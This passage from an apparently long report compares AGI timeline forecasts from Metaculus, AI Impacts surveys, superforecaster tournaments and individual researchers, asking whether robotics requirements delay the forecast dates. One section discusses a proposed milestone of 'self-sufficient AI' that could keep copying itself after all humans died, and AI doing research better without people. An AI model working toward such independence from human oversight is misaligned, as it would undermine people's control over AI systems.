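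The arrival dates of robotic and mental abilities are probably partly correlated. More computing power and better general models help with both kinds of task, and a war over Taiwan or strict regulation would probably delay both. Robots could instead tend to come late in futures where mental abilities come early, for example if companies moved their best engineers from robots to chatbots, but this seems unlikely to be the main pattern. However, the general-AI question requires one system to meet all the criteria, which could take longer than if different systems could meet different criteria.

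The same arithmetic applies to the mental criteria. If a question had four independent criteria, each with a 50% chance of being met by 2030, the chance of meeting all four would be about 6%. Some of the gap between the Metaculus questions could therefore come from the harder written tests and the harder Turing test, even if robots were no obstacle.

If the Metaculus community gives a 50% chance that a system will meet all four criteria by 8 November 2030, it must, to be consistent, give at least a 50% chance that a system will meet the robotic model-car criterion by then, since that is one of the four. The second forecast is fairly bold for robotics, although a developer's statement could satisfy the criterion without a finished car.

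If the general-AI question's mental criteria take at least as long to meet as all the weakly-general criteria, removing the car requirement could bring the general-AI median forward to no earlier than September 2027. The requirement would then account for roughly 3.2 years at most, and probably less. This reasoning fails if the SAT condition or the video game is what keeps the weakly-general date from being earlier. AI might then pass the harder mental tests before it meets all the weakly-general criteria, and the car requirement could account for more than 3.2 years.

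### A tournament that replaced the robot with a video game

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. Superforecasters are people who have been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on questions about the next year or so.

One question was close to the comparison that Metaculus lacks. It kept the general-AI question's adversarial Turing test, broad knowledge test and programming problems, but replaced the model car with learning *Montezuma's Revenge* in 100 hours or less. Hadshar reports a median of 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. On the day the forecasts closed, the Metaculus median for the version with the car was 2040.

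The tournament's dates were 6 years later for the experts and 20 years later for the superforecasters, even though learning a video game is very likely easier for an AI system than building a model car. Removing the robot should have made the dates earlier, but changing who answered had a bigger effect in the opposite direction.

The superforecasters' and experts' forecasts also differed by 14 years on the same wording, more than the 12 years between the two Metaculus questions that day. Both groups were small, with at most 34 superforecasters and 24 experts answering, and both were very uncertain. The superforecasters gave a 5% chance by 2035 and a 95% chance only by 2120. Still, a comparison between one group's forecast of "AGI with robots" and another's forecast of "AGI without robots" may mostly reflect the difference between the groups.

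The participants explained their disagreement in team summaries. One team wrote that its members differed mainly in whether they extrapolated from very recent trends or looked back on some 75 years of optimistic predictions about AI. Others disagreed about whether larger versions of existing models would be enough or researchers needed a new breakthrough. At least one team noted that the Metaculus date for AGI had dropped by 15 years in recent months, but the superforecasters evidently didn't find this very persuasive.

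Metaculus forecasters are self-selected, so the site's AI questions probably attract people who are already interested in AI and expect a lot from it. In January 2023, members of Samotsvety, a forecasting team that had followed AI closely, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030 and 63% by 2050, which puts their median in the early 2040s. Their definition was a demanding Turing test with no robot, yet their date was close to Metaculus's date for the question that requires one. ChatGPT came out between the tournament and the Samotsvety forecast, which may explain part of the difference between Samotsvety and the superforecasters.

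The tournament is also evidence that the definition of AGI can greatly affect forecasts. After it ended, the organisers surveyed participants about a stricter kind of AGI, cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or transform the world about as profoundly. The superforecasters gave it a 13% chance by 2070 and the experts 25%, although both groups' median dates for passing the four tests were before 2070. But full substitution for labour includes all office work as well as physical work, and it has to be cheap, so these figures don't isolate the effect of physical work either. The follow-up survey also had more respondents than the tournament question and offered no reward for accuracy.

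It isn't obvious which group deserves more trust. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. This is a reason to give the superforecasters' 2060 date less weight than their reputation suggests, although underestimating progress over 18 months doesn't prove that someone is underestimating it over 40 years.

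### Questions about single physical tasks

A forecast about one physical task avoids the problem of combined criteria. If many people had forecast when a robot would build the Ferrari, we could compare their date directly with forecasts of mental abilities. But the available questions are about other tasks, and few people have answered them.

The closest question is Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer on their own?* In June 2026, its median was 13 August 2030, from only 19 forecasters. Metaculus users list the need to handle several components with millimetre precision as a reason it could take longer, and standardised parts as a reason it could happen sooner. Building a PC is probably about as difficult as building a detailed model, but this question requires robots that are on sale, whereas one laboratory prototype would be enough for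 the Ferrari model. The median for the general-AI question that month was February 2033, two and a half years later. If the 19 forecasters are roughly right, assembly skill alone doesn't explain a date as late as 2033.

Metaculus' *When will there be machine-kindergartner parity in LEGO construction?* had 214 forecasters and a median forecast of September 2026 at the end of 2024. Matching a kindergartner is easier than meeting the model-car criterion, which requires following the instructions for a model Formula One car. Manifold has a harder market on a humanoid robot assembling a LEGO set of at least 5,000 pieces in one continuous attempt. The set must be one that nobody has released before, which prevents the developer from training the robot on the same kit. The model-car criterion allows such training.

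In March 2026, the harder LEGO market's headline date was June 2034, which is an average. The traders gave a 57% chance that a robot would succeed by the end of 2029, so their median was in 2029. The average is about five years later because they also gave some probability to much later dates, including a 6% chance of success between 2050 and 2100. Manifold's copy of the general-AI question also reports an average, 2036, which shouldn't be compared with a Metaculus median. Only four people had traded in the LEGO market, so a single confident trader could easily have changed the result.

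In November 2025, Manifold's market on whether a robot will pass the coffee test before 2029 stood at 56%, with 18 traders. That is considerably more optimistic than the anonymous expert median of 2034 that Gunz cited for the same test. The market allows 20 minutes, so a robot that takes five times as long as a person would probably fail. One trader bought shares after watching a video of a newly launched robot, and someone pointed out that its maker was still collecting training data from its first customers' homes. Another asked why the probability jumped so much between the 2029 and 2030 versions of the market, though with so few traders there may be no good reason.

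### Do forecasters read the criteria?

A common complaint about both Metaculus questions is that forecasters answer the titles, which don't mention robots, and ignore the resolution criteria. If the complaint is right, the gap between the medians measures how much later people expect "general" AI than "weakly general" AI, however they understand those terms, and the requirement to assemble a model car has almost no effect on it.

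Some evidence supports the complaint. Metaculus users can propose and vote on key factors that might change the date. In the February 2026 copy from Longterm Wiki, eight of the ten factors for the general-AI question are visible, and none of them is about robots. A war over Taiwan had 83 votes and strong US regulation had 50. The PC question, by contrast, has factors about precision and standard parts. But a forecaster might read the model-car criterion carefully and still think a war would affect the date most.

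Another Metaculus forecast, of the time between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, is hard to reconcile with the medians. Its median was 28 months in October 2026. Adding that to the median date for weak AGI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for a system that can build a model car and pass three written or spoken tests. Adding medians is only a rough guide, and just 357 people answered the superintelligence question, so the forecasts may come from different people. Alternatively, forecasters may think that even a superintelligence would have to wait for someone to build good robotic hands.

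Other evidence suggests that people do read the criteria. The Manifold commenter who worried about SAT questions in training data was discussing one of the most obscure conditions in the weakly-general-AI question. That question's median forecast may also be evidence. It stayed about two years away from December 2024 to June 2026, although AI models improved greatly in that time. This could happen if forecasters thought that models could pass most of the tests but that nobody would bother to run them under the right conditions. It could also happen if forecasters ignored the criteria and raised their own standard for "general" each time a new model came out.

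Paying close attention to resolution criteria also has drawbacks. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* complains that forecasting sites are always catching people out with these criteria. A forecaster who reads the general-AI question closely will spend time on whether a developer's statement is credible or whether a bundle of models is unified, so the date they give will partly depend on how they expect the judges to decide.

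Meeting the criteria also would not necessarily convince people that AGI had arrived. A Manifold market with seven traders, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance of yes. Its creator will decide the answer by judging whether he or she would call the system that resolves the Metaculus question AGI. A system could build the car and pass the three other tests without being able to carry out a month-long project or do original research, so many people might decline to call it AGI for reasons unrelated to its physical abilities.

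## Expert surveys: what the wording of the question changes

In December 2024 AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asked AI researchers when machines would do all human work better and more cheaply than people. The median date was 2042 in one group and 2098 in another, which got a slightly different question. Both questions include physical work such as plumbing, so the 56-year gap is not the result of one question leaving it out.

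### Every task and every occupation

One of the two questions is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether automation is feasible, even if no one adopts it.

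The other question is about full automation of labour. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, defines this as the point when people could build machines that do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The instructions about juries and feasibility are the same for both questions.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Impacts Survey* points out that the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers all tasks, "period". A system that could do every desk job but couldn't fit a boiler would not be HLMI. People often take the term to mean mental work only, perhaps because of the word "intelligence".

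AI Impacts asked respondents to disregard adoption when forecasting full automation of labour. Taken literally, the definition requires only that someone could build the machines, not that anyone has. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, mistakenly describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If it did, that would explain the later date, since replacing the world's workers could take decades after the technology was ready.

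An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Full automation of labour therefore shouldn't come later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and it could come earlier, since some tasks belong to no occupation. Deciding what to do next and dealing with surprises are also tasks, so "every task" should include them.

### The four rounds

AI Impacts has run the survey four times. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents in each round, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the dates from the latest round.

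| Round | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 | 104–105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 it invited people who had published at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and for the latest round it drew on six venues. It sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, about 10%, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues. AI Impacts released the results in September 2026, so the 2042 date reflects what researchers thought 21 months earlier.

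The dates come from averaging people's answers. In 2023, for example, AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The group's date is the year when the average probability reaches 50%. When opinion is divided, a few people's answers can move this date a lot. Suppose 55 people in 100 are certain that something will happen within 30 years and the other 45 are certain that it will take more than 150. The average passes 50% within 30 years. If six of the 55 switch to the later view, it doesn't pass 50% for more than 150 years.

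The disagreement may be milder than it appears at the 50% level, because the two groups differ much less over how soon machines might be able to do everything than over how long it might take. In the 2023 round, respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation of labour a 10% chance by 2037. That gap is ten years, compared with 69 years at the 50% level.

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for full automation of labour moved 26 years later, while the date for HLMI moved a year or two earlier. If researchers had a settled view of when machines will outperform people at everything, the two dates would have moved in the same direction.

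### Why jobs sound harder than tasks

No respondent gave dates for both high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation. AI Impacts gave each person a random subset of the questions, and in 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and 774 the one about full automation. Because the split was random, the groups should have held similar views on average. The gap between the two dates exceeded 50 years in all four rounds, which is too large and consistent to be chance, so it must come from the questions.

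What respondents had just been thinking about may explain the gap. Before the question on full automation, AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do the jobs of a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher. Thinking about a surgeon's job may remind respondents of difficulties that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. If people who answer the HLMI question tend to forget about physical work, and people who answer the full automation question have just been reminded of it, physical work could explain some of the gap even though neither definition includes more of it than the other.

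The answers about particular jobs suggest that manual work isn't the main reason respondents put full automation as late as 2138. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers in the 2016 round expected AI to be able to drive a truck by 2027, work in retail by 2031 and work as a surgeon by 2053. All three dates are earlier than the round's 2061 date for HLMI. If surgery was the hardest manual job respondents had in mind, manual work would have delayed full automation only until 2053, and something else must account for the remaining 85 years. Some respondents may have thought of manual jobs harder than surgery. Being asked about all occupations may also have led respondents to search for the one job that machines will never manage, which might be a priest or a head of state as easily as a roofer.

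The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, thinks most of the researchers had no settled opinion. He compares the result to a 2010 poll in which more people supported the right of "gays" to serve in the military than the right of "homosexuals". Many respondents had spent their careers on narrower problems, such as computer vision, and may never have considered when machines would surpass people at everything. When people make up an answer on the spot, small changes in wording can have large effects.

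In the 2016 round, the wording of a question unrelated to bodies or jobs moved the forecast by six years. Researchers asked for the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to classify images gave 2020. When AI Impacts instead named the year 2026 and asked for the probability, researchers also answered 50%.

Alexander's explanation fits the evidence best, though it doesn't explain why forecasts for occupations are always later than those for tasks. AI Impacts doesn't claim to know. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the latest round are unsure why the gap is so large and think that the definitions and the way of asking may both contribute. They could learn more by also asking about the four jobs before the HLMI question, or by replacing the truck driver and the surgeon with an accountant and a translator. If the gap shrank when the survey listed only desk jobs,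 thinking about physical work would be part of the cause.

Until someone does this, the 56-year gap can't be used to estimate how long robotics will take. The 2042 date also can't be used for a definition of AGI that has no physical requirement, because HLMI already has one.

### Folding laundry and writing essays

The survey's individual milestones are a better test, because some are clearly physical and others clearly mental. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 milestones in 2016 and 2022, including three that need a robot. Alexander lists the median date for each and his judgement, from about 2023, of which ones AI had reached.

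| Milestone | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | Reached by 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical** | | | |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | Mid-2021 | 2027 | No |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2026 | 2027 | No |
| Beat the best humans in a 5 km race | 2026 | 2032 | No |
| **Mental** | | | |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | Yes, 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | Yes, 2021 |
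| Provide phone banking as well as a human | 2022 | 2027 | No |
| Beat the best humans at *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | No |
| Match top students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | No |
| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 2046 | 2032 | No |

The researchers expected the physical milestones to take about as long as the others. The median date for the three physical milestones was 2026 in the 2016 survey and 2027 in the 2022 survey, the same as for the other 29. The milestones with much later dates were research mathematics, the Putnam competition and writing a best-seller, none of which requires a body. If AGI had meant passing all 32 milestones, removing the three physical ones would not have changed the latest date, which in both surveys was for proving publishable theorems.

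This is evidence about what researchers expected, and they seem to have been wrong about the order in which AI would reach the milestones. By Alexander's grading, AI had reached between nine and eleven of the 29 non-physical milestones by 2023 (his tables differ slightly) and none of the three physical ones. Alone, this is weak evidence that physical tasks are harder. If the successes had been spread at random over all 32 milestones, there would have been about a 30% chance that none were physical.

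Later results strengthen the case somewhat. In 2016, researchers expected machines to fold laundry as well as the best humans about five years before they could write simple Python algorithms. AI could write them in 2021, but in early 2026 robots still took about five times as long as a person to fold a towel. Robots had also assembled only parts of a piece of furniture, so assembling "any LEGO set" seems some way off. The race is probably the easiest of the three tasks, since humanoid robots now run marathons and running doesn't require handling unfamiliar objects.

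The forecast date for laundry also receded. Laundry was about five and a half years away in 2016 and still five years away in 2022. Between the two rounds, the typical date across all 32 milestones moved three years later, while the date for laundry moved five and a half years and the date for the race moved six. But the dates for several mental tasks, such as learning Atari games quickly, slipped by similar amounts, and the LEGO date moved by only one year.

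All of these dates are doubtful. The 2022 respondents expected AI to play poker at World Series level by 2027, although Pluribus had already beaten a World Series champion in 2019. They put five other milestones between four and ten years away, and Alexander's judges thought ChatGPT reached all five about three months later. Alexander found almost no correlation, around 0.1 to 0.2, between the tasks the experts expected AI to master first and the ones it did. Given this record, the fact that experts saw no difference between physical and mental tasks is weak evidence that there is none.

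### A later date without any robots

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, asked its panel of experts about AGI in April and May 2026 and reported the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its definition covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical, but the AI has to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every one of them. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

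The condition makes the dates look earlier than unconditional forecasts would be. A forecaster who shared both of the experts' median views, an 80% chance that the condition holds and a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 if it does, would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40%, so her unconditional median date would be later.

Even without this adjustment, 2050 is about 17 years later than the Metaculus median, as of June 2026, for the general-AI question, which requires a robot to build a model car. It is also eight years later than the date for HLMI, which covers all physical work, so a question that leaves out robots doesn't necessarily get an earlier date.

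The word "every" probably makes the panel's definition much harder to meet. The Metaculus question requires only assembling one model car and passing three other tests. A system that beats nearly all programmers, lawyers and accountants would still fail the panel's definition if the top tenth of psychotherapists were better than it. As with the criteria of the Metaculus questions, each extra occupation can only push the date later, though the last few may add little delay, since an AI that could do nearly all the jobs could probably do the rest too.

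The panel may also be more cautious than some other groups. Portfolio notes that its median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, but more than the general public does on 71% of the questions.

A small survey from October 2026 had a contrasting result. The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% in three to five. The median respondent therefore expects it between about 2029 and 2031.

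The Cybernews and Forecasting Research Institute surveys took place within six months of each other, and neither required any physical work, yet their forecast dates are about 20 years apart. Physical requirements therefore don't explain the difference.

### Skill, breadth and who answers

The surveys differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which differences change the forecast date. The table lists the main ones, with the Metaculus question for comparison.

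| Forecast | Physical work | Skill required | Breadth | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernews, October 2026 | None | A well-trained person | A wide range of intellectual tasks | About 2029–2031 |
| Metaculus general-AI question, June 2026 | One model car | Mostly 90% on written tests | Four tests | 2033 |
| AI Impacts, HLMI, December 2024 | All | Better and cheaper than workers | Every task | 2042 |
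| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | None | Better than the 90th percentile | Every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labour, December 2024 | All | Better and cheaper than workers | Every occupation | 2098 |

The forecast dates don't follow the amount of physical work each definition requires. They fit breadth better, since the two definitions that require less than "every" have the earliest dates. But five forecasts from different groups can't show that breadth is the cause.

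Comparisons within a single survey are more reliable because the same people answer the same kind of question. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the tasks that humans are currently paid to do. The median respondent expected a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of these tasks in 25 years, and 99% of them in 50 years. Broadening the requirement from 90% to 99% of tasks therefore doubled the median forecast.

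Physical work makes up far too large a share of all tasks to fit within those last nine points. Epoch AI estimates that about 34% of job tasks in the US can be done remotely, leaving 66% that can't. Even an AI that did every remote task would therefore have to do about 85% of in-person tasks (56 of the 66 points) to reach 90% overall. If Epoch AI's estimate is roughly right, the respondents expected most physical and face-to-face work to be automatable by about 2043, and the few remaining exceptions, which may or may not be manual, to take another 25 years.

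The respondents' idea of automation was fairly loose. They thought that 21.5% of paid tasks could already be automated in 2018 and that the share would reach 40% by 2023. All remote work makes up less than 40% of paid tasks, and AI agents were still failing at nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index in 2025.

There is less evidence on the effect of skill level. Two of the AI Impacts milestones concern Atari games. In 2016, researchers expected AI to beat novices at half the games by 2021 and to beat the best players five years later, in 2026. In 2022, researchers gave 2027 for both. The novice milestone in both years also limited the AI to 20 minutes of training, so the two milestones differ in more than skill. Still, the comparison gives no reason to think that the 90th-percentile requirement alone could delay a forecast date by decades.

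Forecasts also depend on who answers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the conference a person attended had a statistically significant effect on every forecast. People at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than people at the two general AI conferences. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) raises the same worry about an older, much-cited survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Of its 170 respondents, 72 had attended a conference on AGI, while only 29 came from a list of the 100 most-cited researchers in AI. The AGI researchers were also the most likely to reply, and people who choose to work on AGI may well be those who expect it soon.

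Müller and Bostrom also used the term HLMI, but defined it as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. This is a far lower bar than AI Impacts' "every task better and more cheaply", so a chart that combines HLMI dates from both sources reflects the difference in definition as well as any change in opinion.

None of these surveys varied only the physical requirement. AI Impacts already splits its respondents at random, so it could easily ask one group about every task and another about every task that a person can do at a computer, with the same wording otherwise. The difference between the two groups' predicted dates would show how much longer researchers think the physical work will take, although their forecasting record on laundry and poker is a reason not to trust the answer too much.

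## Forecasters who date remote work and physical work separately

When the same person gives dates for both remote work and physical work, readers can measure the gap between them without comparing different groups of forecasters. But very few forecasters have published both dates, and those who have disagree about whether physical work will lag by months or by decades.

### A debate from 2023

*AI Timelines*, published by Habryka, is a three-hour written debate between Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI), Ajeya Cotra (then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy) and Ege Erdil (of Epoch AI). Habryka asked them when AI systems would "be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs". Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40, or roughly 2027, 2036 and 2063.

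These forecasts are now old, but they show how much forecasters can disagree even when the question excludes physical work. The three differed by up to 36 years, and Erdil also thought there was a one-in-three chance that the milestone would take more than 75 years.

Habryka's second question was when humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023. That would require an enormous amount of building, but it isn't a test of manual skill, and he didn't ask for a date for robots. In the comments on *AI Timelines*, a reader noticed that Kokotajlo put the energy milestone four years after the remote-work one.

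In the same comments, Kokotajlo guessed that AI would first become able to do 99% of the remote tasks of 2023, and then 99% of all the tasks of 2023, including physical ones. He expected both in the same year, "possibly within the same month". Machines would take longer to actually do 99% of the tasks, partly because someone would have to manufacture the robots.

A lag of less than a year is surprisingly short. Only about a third of job tasks are remote, so an AI that can do 99% of all tasks must be able to do at least 98% of the in-person ones. Nobody could design and test a better robot hand in a month. Kokotajlo may have expected that good enough robots would already exist and lack only the software. Or he may have counted a task as automatable once an AI knew how to automate it, in which case his second milestone doesn't require a working robot. He explained why he expected the milestones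 in that order, but not why so close together.

Cotra gave no separate date for physical work, but she told Habryka that AI would meet every plausible definition of AGI within a period of "a few years", presumably including those with a physical requirement. She also had a reason to expect some lag, because she thought the first AI systems able to speed up AI research would do so through heavy training on research, without a person's ability to pick up something entirely new. She said that such a system, if given a body, wouldn't learn to catch antelope very quickly.

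Erdil's late date for remote work doesn't imply a long lag before physical work is automated too. If automating remote work takes 40 years, robots also have 40 years to improve, and they might catch up without help from advanced AI. In his median scenario, AI takes over more and more tasks until it is better than people at everything.

### Where the three stand now

In early 2025, Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was still 2027. That spring, his group, the AI Futures Project, published a scenario in which AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The group's next model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project reported earlier dates again, with Kokotajlo's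 median for full coding automation moving from late 2029 to mid-2028.

None of these is a date for physical work, because the group defines even superintelligence by "virtually all cognitive tasks". *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligent AI to pour resources into robotics and create a robot economy within months. He therefore still seems to expect a short lag, but now measures it from superintelligence instead of the automation of remote work.

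Cotra's timelines also became substantially shorter. In a later comment on Habryka's post of the debate, she said this was because AI agents had improved at tasks of a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. She put herself close to another commenter, who was about halfway between her old view and Kokotajlo's. Halfway here means the geometric mean, which for 13 and 4 years is about 7 years.

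Erdil still defends timelines of several decades, partly because he expects Moravec's paradox to cause serious trouble once companies deploy AI agents widely.

### When AI could survive without people

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, January 2026) proposes a physical milestone far stricter than any in the usual definitions of AGI. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human died. Robots would have to keep the power stations running, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the chips, and put up buildings to house them. Cotra thinks this could happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

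Unlike most definitions of AGI, Cotra's milestone requires deployment. If people were still running the power grid when they died, AI systems capable of running it might not be able to build enough robots in time. Cotra expects deployment to take at most a couple of years after AI has the necessary abilities, because the AI industry is lightly regulated and keen to automate itself. Her milestone is easier than full automation of labour in one respect, since the AI population would not need nurses or hairdressers.

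In January 2026, Cotra put a world that runs without people ten years away, in early 2036. In 2023, her median for remote work alone was also 2036. Her view of AI changed that much in a little over two years, so even one person's dates are comparable only if they are from about the same time.

Cotra later divided the route into smaller steps in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. AI reaches "adequacy" in AI research when the research could continue at all without people, "parity" when losing the AI systems would slow it down more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when it would go faster without people. She expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. She applies the same terms to AI production, which covers everything from chip factories to power plants, and self-sufficiency is roughly adequacy in production.

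Adding up these intervals puts parity in research at around 2030 and supremacy at around 2031. If self-sufficiency arrives by 2036, the physical side lags research supremacy by about five years at most. The figure is rough because "a couple of years" is loose and "more likely than not within ten years" allows a median earlier than 2036. The research half of the estimate may already be out of date. The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026) reports that in March, Cotra wrote that she had underestimated AI again and that it was already starting to meet her January predictions. If only her research dates move earlier, the lag gets longer.

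Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagrees with Cotra on almost every physical question. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion for the magazine Asterisk, they both estimated when AI would become self-sufficient. Lee's median was 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. But he had also written that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within 10 years. Because that isn't a median, the lag he expects between those abilities and self-sufficiency can't be calculated exactly, but it is probably decades.

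Lee could also imagine an AI running a whole society by giving instructions to people who wear cameras and earpieces. He thinks this would be possible, at least in theory, a decade or more before robots can do everything people can do at a reasonable cost.

| Forecaster and year | Remote or mental milestone | Physical milestone | Lag | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2023 (history) | Able to replace "99% of current fully remote jobs": 2027 | Able to do 99% of all 2023 tasks: same year | Under a year | Full coding automation in mid-2028; robot economy months after superintelligence |
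| Cotra, 2023 (history) | Same wording: 2036 | Every plausible meaning of AGI: no date | "A few years" for all meanings | Substantially earlier by 2025 |
| Erdil, 2023 (history) | Same wording: 2063 | None | None given | Still expected several decades |
| Cotra, 2026 | AI does better research without people: about 2031 | Self-sufficient AI: more likely than not by early 2036 | About five years or less | Thought by March that she had underestimated AI |
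| Lee, 2026 | Mental abilities for self-sufficiency: wouldn't be surprised by 2036 | Self-sufficient AI: about 2076 | Probably decades | None |

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about robots and partly about how fast AI could invent radically new technology. Cotra gives some weight to the possibility that very intelligent AI will invent something like tiny semi-biological machines that copy themselves. An AI population might then become self-sufficient without anyone building a robot that can fix a sink. Lee doubts that AI systems could make such discoveries so fast.

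### Hands, touch and training data

Cotra thinks poor "brains" are probably a bigger obstacle for humanoid robots than poor bodies. If she is right, physical work could be automated soon after remote work, because companies already build thousands of humanoids a year and better software could quickly make them useful. Lee thinks the bodies aren't good enough either. He told Cotra that dancing is fairly easy for robots because it is mostly physics, while picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force.

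The roboticist Rodney Brooks has made a related argument, which Clara Collier, who moderated the discussion, summarised as saying that engineers don't yet have sensors that could record the signals people use when they handle things. AI companies trained chatbots on text that people had already written, but nobody has a comparable record of what fingers feel. If manual skill depends on those signals, AI can't learn it from any amount of video.

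Collier also gave the usual reply, that machines can compensate for a missing sense with others. Self-driving cars have cameras that are worse than human eyes, but they add lidar and radar. Denain and Rivière (2026) give some evidence for this in robotics in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, noting that software has often compensated for limited hardware and that Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. But turning a key in a known lock is a much narrower test than the work of an electrician, who has to feel for a loose wire behind a wall. Brooks's argument seems weaker than it did a few years ago for household chores, and largely untested for skilled trades.

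Some knowledge is also missing from the textbooks. Lee thinks it could take decades to restart the world's chip factories if all their workers disappeared and only the machines and manuals remained, because thousands of workers know things like which settings keep one particular machine from failing. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. The profit motive is strongest for chip factories and weaker for the mines and small suppliers further up the chain, so for those she relies on general-purpose robots that can learn unfamiliar jobs.

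### Reliability and the last 1%

Lee's main evidence comes from machines that already work. Six years before the discussion, he visited a university campus where a company called Starship was running delivery robots. Each was a box on wheels that carried lunch at four miles an hour, and he wrote that they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee blames some mixture of engineering work, repairs and thin profits, and doesn't think the robots needed a technical breakthrough.

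He tells a similar story about self-driving cars. Ten years ago, Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, but it turned out to be very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%, which requires making a hundredth as many errors.

Cotra used the same example in 2023. She told Habryka that computer vision had seemed good enough for self-driving cars five to ten years earlier, except in rare or adversarial situations, which took bigger models and a lot more tinkering to handle. Cotra and Lee agree that solving these remaining cases was slow, but disagree about why. Cotra thinks the main obstacle was software, which improves faster as AI improves. Lee also points to factories and regulatory approval, which smarter language models wouldn't obviously speed up.

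Repair is a separate problem. Lee contrasts the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days. The overheating finger motors in the HomeBody demonstration are consistent with Lee's description.

For many definitions of AGI, though, a robot that breaks down after a few days would be good enough. It could make coffee in a stranger's house or assemble a model car before it needed repairs. Durability matters much more for self-sufficiency, and for definitions that require AI to be cheaper than human workers. Part of Lee's 50 years is therefore spent on durability that most definitions of AGI don't require.

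He also expects companies to keep buying cheap, specialised robots that do 95–99% of a job and hiring a person for the rest, such as carrying a box of parts over to the robot. If he is right, machines could do nearly all physical work long before they could do all of it, which is another reason the dates for "most" and "every" task differ so much.

### Sixteen million humanoids by 2030?

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production has been doubling every six months. Five years at that rate means ten doublings:

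16,000 × 2^10 ≈ 16.4 million humanoids in 2030

The result depends heavily on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Made in 2027 | Made in 2028 | Made in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 256,000 | 1.0 million | 16.4 million |
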